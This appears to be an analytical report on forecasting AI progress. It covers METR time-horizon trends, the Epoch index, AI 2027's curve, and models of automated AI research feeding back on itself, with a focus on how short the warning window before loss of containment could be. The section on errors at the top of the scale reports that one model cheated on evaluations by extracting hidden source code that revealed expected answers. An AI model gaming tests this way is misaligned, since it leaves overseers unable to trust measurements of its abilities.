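| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

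The doubling time gets shorter down each column, but because the periods overlap, this could reflect either continuous acceleration or a single change of pace. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months afterwards. Starting the calculation later would leave out more of the slow years, so the average doubling time would fall even though the pace had changed only once. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether doubling times are still shrinking within the fast period.

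The table also shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks but not the models cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Later estimates of the doubling time do not show it continuing to fall. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, used METR's results up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, nearly the same as in January.

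In November 2026, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is longer than January's 89 days. A rough check gives a similar figure. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the horizon rose from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September, which is 1.7 doublings at about four months each.

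### Why horizons might accelerate without AI researchers

Some forecasters expect the doubling time for task length to shrink even if AI does none of the research. One reason is that doubling the length of a task may add less difficulty when the task is already long. Somebody who can work for an hour but not for two may lack basic skills, such as keeping track of a plan or noticing a mistake, whereas somebody who can complete a one-week project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-week one. Employers rely on this when they hire people for years after a one-week trial. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last, and a steady rate of improvement produces shorter and shorter doubling times.

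AI research might reach this stage early. Methods change so quickly at AI companies that few projects there are likely to last much longer than a year. An AI that could reliably do six-month projects might therefore be able to do nearly all the research, even if it couldn't do a ten-year project such as designing a power station.

However, the comparison with people may not hold. AI systems already pass many employers' tests for job applicants, but they can't do most of the jobs. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Being able to do a series of short tasks is not enough to succeed at these.

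The other reason is that an AI that never failed, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI can be built, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, since one could equally conclude that developers won't reach an infinite horizon on their present course. An AI could also be far more capable than people while still failing half the time at tasks that would take a person ten thousand years.

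Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon might mean less than it seems to. He compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. As a machine approaches perfect reliability, this time goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system did the kinds of task in METR's set without failing. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

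A simple model shows how this could produce accelerating growth. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If the chance is 10%, its 50% horizon is 6.6 hours; if it is 1%, the horizon is 69 hours. If developers cut the error rate by the same proportion every year, the horizon grows exponentially. If they cut it by two percentage points every year, from 10% to 8% and then to 6%, it reaches zero after five years and the horizon becomes infinite. The first doubling takes about two and a half years, the second half as long, and so on, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own development. Yet the error rate has fallen by the same amount every year. (Real systems do not fit this model exactly. It would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth.)

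It would also be very hard to confirm that a system had become almost perfectly reliable. Measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of varied tasks at each length. If 2% of them were faulty, a perfect system would pass only 98% of the tasks, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast to assume that horizons grow faster than exponentially is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In many simulations from its timelines model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The model added a separate speed-up from AI doing research, so doubling times would shrink even without it.

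In June 2025, a critic writing as titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 40 months, whatever the present horizon is. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in about 30 months. Starting from 15 seconds instead adds only about five months, whereas with a constant four-month doubling time it would add nearly two years. The model's forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on what AI could do at the time. The critic also found that the curve fitted past horizons poorly.

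Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He still found it plausible that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, for conceptual reasons like those above, which don't require the acceleration to appear in past data already. This position is coherent, but the historical trend then gives the faster-than-exponential curve little support, so a forecaster has to justify it by argument.

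The group's later AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, relates the horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) rather than directly to the date. By default, it still assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. Doubling times in months need not shrink, however, because if investment slows, effective compute can grow slowly enough to offset this.

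Measured time horizons have been shorter than those in the AI 2027 scenario. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the accelerating line on a graph for AI 2027 was at four hours for the end of 2025, at 80% success, whereas GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The scenario's figure for July 2026 was 11 hours, according to the futurist Ramez Naam, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that spring, was about three. These results count against that particular curve, but they don't rule out a slower acceleration or one that starts later.

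### Errors at the top of the scale

An acceleration would show first in the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. As of March 2026, METR's test set contained no task longer than 30 hours. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates below 16 hours are also very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

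Some of the errors also tend to inflate the latest results most. Estimates of how long a task takes people are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated. METR calculated that correcting for this might cut the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, and an error that raises only the last few points on a graph can make an exponential curve look superexponential.

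METR found a similar problem in its own calculations. A term in the fitting procedure made the curves too shallow, and removing it in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public also lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model scored highly on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon takes about three months to grow from 7 to 12 hours.

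How cheating is counted can affect the measured time horizon far more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, as it normally does, the horizon was 11.3 hours. It was 71 hours when METR excluded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The lowest and highest are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Changing the rule for this one model could therefore make an apparent acceleration appear or disappear.

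Adding harder tasks makes it possible to measure longer time horizons, but doesn't settle which kinds of tasks the horizon should cover. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November study, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The time horizon could therefore rise rapidly on tasks with checkable answers while AI improves much more slowly at choosing what to research.

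Naam sees the same difference inside OpenAI. In the company's research work, the task length at which its models succeeded 80% of the time without help was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that this horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. But the 80% horizon mostly reflects reliability on short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so neither figure measures the models alone.

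### Progress on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on a few long programming tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year.

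The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. This is slightly faster than Epoch's figure, but it is weak evidence that the pace is still rising because it covers a different period and uses a different version of the index.

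Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which corresponds to a doubling every 7.5 months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time are similar, at about seven months for the whole period since 2019 and about four months recently. The rule presumably comes from comparing the two measures, so they would be expected to agree on the average pace. The index's nearly straight rise since 2024 is more informative, because under this rule a straight line means a constant doubling time.

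That conclusion depends on the rule continuing to hold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A point gained at 165 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a point gained at 130. If so, a straight line on the index could hide an acceleration in whatever makes AI dangerous, just as a constant improvement in reliability could produce a horizon that rises to infinity.

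### One step or continuous acceleration

For public models, a single increase in pace around 2024 explains most of the data. The index sped up once and then stayed close to 15 points a year, and the horizon's doubling time fell to between three and four months without clearly falling further. A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers went from using little computing power for it to using a great deal, and they cannot keep up such an increase indefinitely. If this explanation is right, progress should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, though METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

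METR fits an exponential to the horizons. In its March 2025 paper, it compared this with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and found the exponential fitted much better. But the data ended that month and included little more than a year of the faster growth.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged growth rate, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as before. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

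Existing measurements are too imprecise to rule out a gradual acceleration. If the doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by 10% at each doubling, as in AI 2027, then after 16 months the time horizon is less than twice as long as it would be with a constant four-month doubling time. That difference is within METR's usual margin of error. After 26 months the accelerating horizon is eleven times as long as the steady one, which would be hard to miss if METR had tasks long enough to measure it. But by then only 14 months would remain before the accelerating curve reached infinity.

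## How automated AI research feeds back on itself

AI has never done all of its own research, so no one has been able to measure how fast progress would be if it did. Forecasters instead use models of how research effort turns into better software. With the simplest models, they assume a fixed number of chips and estimate whether a growing workforce of automated researchers would outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

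In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the improvements in two papers let the same chips run two researchers. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so the next doubling requires more papers. The table compares two cases.

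| Doubling | Automated researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Doubling times stay constant if each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers are then available to write them. If each doubling needs three times as many papers, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

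### The growth equation

Economists express the same contest in a more general form, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

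Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, g:

g = E^λ / A^β.

As long as people do the research, E rises only when companies hire more of them, and g falls unless hiring keeps up with the growing difficulty. Under full automation, the labour comes from the software. If software that is twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers on the same chips, E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate is then

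g = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is another constant (k^λ). If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. One can also read r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

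This is the curve kA¹⁺ᵉ from the arithmetic of shrinking doubling times, where e = λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which λ is in effect 1 and software doubles in a month when full automation begins. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so the next ones take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even then, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the present rate of improvement in frontier AI, including gains from more and better chips. Progress could therefore be dangerously fast in the first year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

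### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

Chan and colleagues set the equation's parameters by averaging estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

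For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. That is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

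At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Suppose the first clear sign of danger and the loss of containment are three doublings apart. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the warning window would be 13.5 months. In this calibration, the window is 10.5 months if the sign comes just as full automation begins, and two months if it comes six doublings later.

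The equation can't hold for much longer than that. After the ninth doubling, it predicts infinitely many more in about seven weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real research could not do this, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, although full automation would probably suddenly increase the amount of research labour. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level systems need as much computing power to run as today's, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. In Forethought's *How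 quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast as in recent years. At that starting pace, the nine doublings would take about two months instead of 17.

However, a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast, with no loss from researchers getting in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

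If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use to account for duplicated effort, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 37 months. Forecasters who agree on r, which determines whether progress accelerates, can therefore still disagree by years about how soon it becomes very fast.

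### The evidence on r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast research effort and software efficiency had grown. They measured effort by the number of papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used existing estimates for efficiency, which track how quickly researchers had reduced the computing power needed for a given result. They then calculated which values of r fit both.

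The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values at which progress would slow down.

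Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts between network layers that owe much to work in computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, the true r is higher than the estimate. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that efficiency rose steadily. Computer chess has much better records of progress because programs have ratings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists an earlier estimate for chess of 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12.

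Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring inputs at a single company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, as they propose, these figures give an r of about 0.96. If computing power for experiments stopped growing, r would be lower still. But this method leaves out research done outside OpenAI, so this estimate may also be too low.

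Estimates of r draw on past conditions, which differ from full automation in ways that could bias the estimates in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers improved software while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and that some improvements pay off only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer such improvements. On the other hand, most estimates leave out what developers do to improve a model after its initial training.

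Davidson and Houlden's own estimate depends heavily on such corrections. They began with an r of 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training makes automated researchers more able as well as more numerous, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after initial training. They then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to design software for, and to 1.2 because they expected easy improvements to run short by 2030. The smallest of these corrections changed r by 0.5, and the final estimate is only 0.2 above the threshold of 1.

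### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden used this estimate in a simulation that begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They ran it many times with values drawn from the ranges below.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
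| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth, less important parameter sets how strongly extra labour affects the pace. The simulation lowers r with each doubling until r reaches zero at the limit, so even runs that accelerate at first eventually slow down.

In about 60% of the simulation runs, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to chips, and the simulation adds no chips, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

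The initial speed-up could produce both results almost by itself. The simulation treats every doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so 60% of the initial speed-ups are more than sixfold, enough for three years of progress in one year if the pace never changes. About 17% are more than 20-fold, enough for ten years of progress on the same assumption. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and those that slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

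The feedback makes more difference over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months requires an 18-fold pace. Only 21% of the runs start at that pace, but 41% achieve it. Ten years in four months would require a 60-fold pace, and although no run starts that fast, 12% reach it. Acceleration after full automation therefore matters a great deal if the warning window is only a few months long.

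Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers. They are least sure of the distance to the limits, which they estimated by guessing how much more efficiently a machine could learn than today's AI systems or the human brain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* would mistake its formal presentation for evidence, when many inputs were guesses. For example, one source for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

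### Before AI does all the research

Progress would speed up before full automation, as AI took over one research task after another. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covers this period and also includes chip research and growing investment. In such a model, each group of tasks that AI takes over speeds up research, so AI can take over the next group sooner.

Later steps in automation also free up relatively more labour for the tasks that remain. Eth and Davidson observe that when AI can do half of the tasks, human researchers can put twice as much effort as before into the rest, and when it can do 95%, they can put in 20 times as much.

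The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The example assumes that without AI's help, developers would automate another fifth of the original tasks every 12 months. It also assumes that AI does its share at negligible cost and that research speed rises in proportion to the human effort on each remaining task.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research speed-up at the end of the step | Time the step takes |
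|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 1.25 | 10.8 months |
| 20 to 40% | 1.7 | 8.4 months |
| 40 to 60% | 2.5 | 6.0 months |
| 60 to 80% | 5 | 3.6 months |
| 80 to 100% | no limit | 1.2 months |

In this example, automating the first fifth of research tasks takes nine times as long as automating the last fifth. The example exaggerates the speed-up, because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate and automated researchers need chips to run on. But the speed-up doesn't depend on r being above 1, since it comes from people doing a shrinking share of the work. If the first clear sign of danger comes when AI does 60% of the research, anyone who estimates the remaining time from the earlier steps will overestimate it.

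A long period of partial automation has an offsetting effect, because AI uses up many of the easy improvements before it can do everything. When Davidson and Houlden had AI's contribution grow over five years in their simulation, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of more than ten years rose to 32%. Because this version starts earlier, they also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits further away, so the increase may come from those changes rather than from the gradual start.

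### More researchers or better ones

The growth equation represents software quality as a single number, A, although software can improve by needing less compute to run or by becoming able to do new things. If A measures how efficiently a given system runs, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. But the existing estimates of r mostly measure training efficiency, and developers usually use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable system rather than to run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the more capable system is worth a proportional increase in researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

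Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could do so, a fast-growing population of automated researchers may also achieve little while it lacks an essential skill.

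Tadepalli therefore replaces the single r with two. One measures returns in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. The other measures returns in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed supply of automated labour has to cover more and more tasks.

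The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency recently doubled about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how much of the work consists of tasks of each length. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the horizon growth that comes from more computing power, he gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

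Both ratios are above the threshold, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

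An r barely above 1 would mean a much slower acceleration. If r is 1.07 in Chan and colleagues' calculation and β is unchanged, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about seven years instead of 17 months. The warning window would then depend far more on how much full automation sped up research at the start.

The efficiency estimate is also the one better data could change most. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. Progress never kept accelerating in the 20% of his draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the draws in the fastest 20%.

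His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the research, so it can't describe full automation. If an AI had better judgement than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. But if such judgement let AI find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers could, progress might accelerate even where both of his ratios suggest that it would not.

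## What could keep progress from accelerating

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate only if labour is all that research needs. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, they depend on one another's results, and some work takes months no matter how many people do it. Some of these obstacles could keep the warning window from shrinking at all, while others would only delay the shrinking or stop it once the window reached some minimum length.

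### Computing power for experiments

A company could run millions of automated researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas. More researchers would then help only if they could reduce the need for large experiments, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or trying ideas on small models first. If every promising idea still needs a large test, most of those ideas will have to wait for chips.

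Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The table uses an invented case in which labour and computing power matter equally at first and computing power then stays fixed.

| Increase in researchers | Increase in research effort if σ = ½ | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
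|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

In the σ = ½ column, no number of researchers can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the growth equation. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when r is above 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so r would have to exceed 3 if computing power had two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any automation.

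They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily use computing power in place of employees, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. In the first version of the analysis, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with 2.58% more computing power per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

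The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions give different estimates because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The price of a unit of computing fell, but the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which looks like a readiness to substitute it for researchers if its price was falling, but like dependence on experiments if their price was rising.

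There are good reasons to doubt both versions. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, whereas the second stayed far below 1 in every check they ran. But the second version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments a company can run constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs under study. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

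The best reply to the compute objection is that experiments need not be large. If a trial with a thousandth of the computing power predicts what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand trials with the computing power needed for one full-size trial. A fixed thousandfold saving does not change the conclusion of Whitfill and Wu's model, but the conclusion could change if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small trials. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but may learn little from them about what works at ever larger scales.

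AI could also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. It estimates that AI's taste doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about eight points under one set of assumptions in the AI Futures Model. Putting the faster rate into that model raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate. The paper calls these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". It measured only some components of taste and assumed the rate would hold throughout.

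If better taste and smaller experiments are not enough, the world can still make more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI could improve chip designs and then automate the factories, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, though the chip technology loop is slower than the software loop and the chip production loop is slower still.

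A shortage of computing power could therefore keep the window from shrinking while the number of chips stays nearly constant. In the σ = ½ example, automation could at most halve a three-year window, and the growing difficulty of research would then lengthen later ones. Once AI speeds up chip production, the window could start to shrink again, but people would have had years of extra notice.

Data could run short as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as a separate input that companies need to turn better algorithms into more capable models. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers rely on reinforcement learning instead, because a computer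 can check the answers quickly. AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can change a training method and measure the effect. Checking answers in biology often requires slow, expensive laboratory work. A data shortage might therefore delay dangerous abilities in some fields while AI continues to speed up AI research.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks' worth of the work instantly. The project now takes one week, so it is ten times as fast as before. It can't get any faster until AI can also do some of the remaining week's work.

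If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/s).

With a = 0.9, AI that works 10 times as fast as people makes research 5.3 times as fast. AI that works 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast, and even faster AI can't push the speedup past 10. Raising a to 0.99 raises that limit to 100. Once AI is fast, automating more tasks therefore speeds up research much more than doing the same tasks faster.

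The formula assumes that every task is indispensable and that nobody can do less of the slow ones. But a company with cheap automated labour might run many rough analyses instead of asking a senior researcher to pick the best one, which would make the bottleneck weaker than the formula implies. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

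Bottlenecks also matter less if they shrink over time. If the share of work that still needs people halves every six months, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up doubles each time, from 10x to 20x to 40x. Research can then keep speeding up even though some task always limits it, provided that improvements don't become harder to find just as quickly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. In the model, progress in one field of research helps others (better chips help software researchers, for instance), and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth became infinite within six years when software research was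 fully automated and only 5% was automated elsewhere. The result held with bottlenecks added, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

This reply is weakest in assuming that automation will advance fast enough. Chan and colleagues write that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how strongly those tasks would constrain progress. Automating the last few per cent of tasks could take as long as automating all the others.

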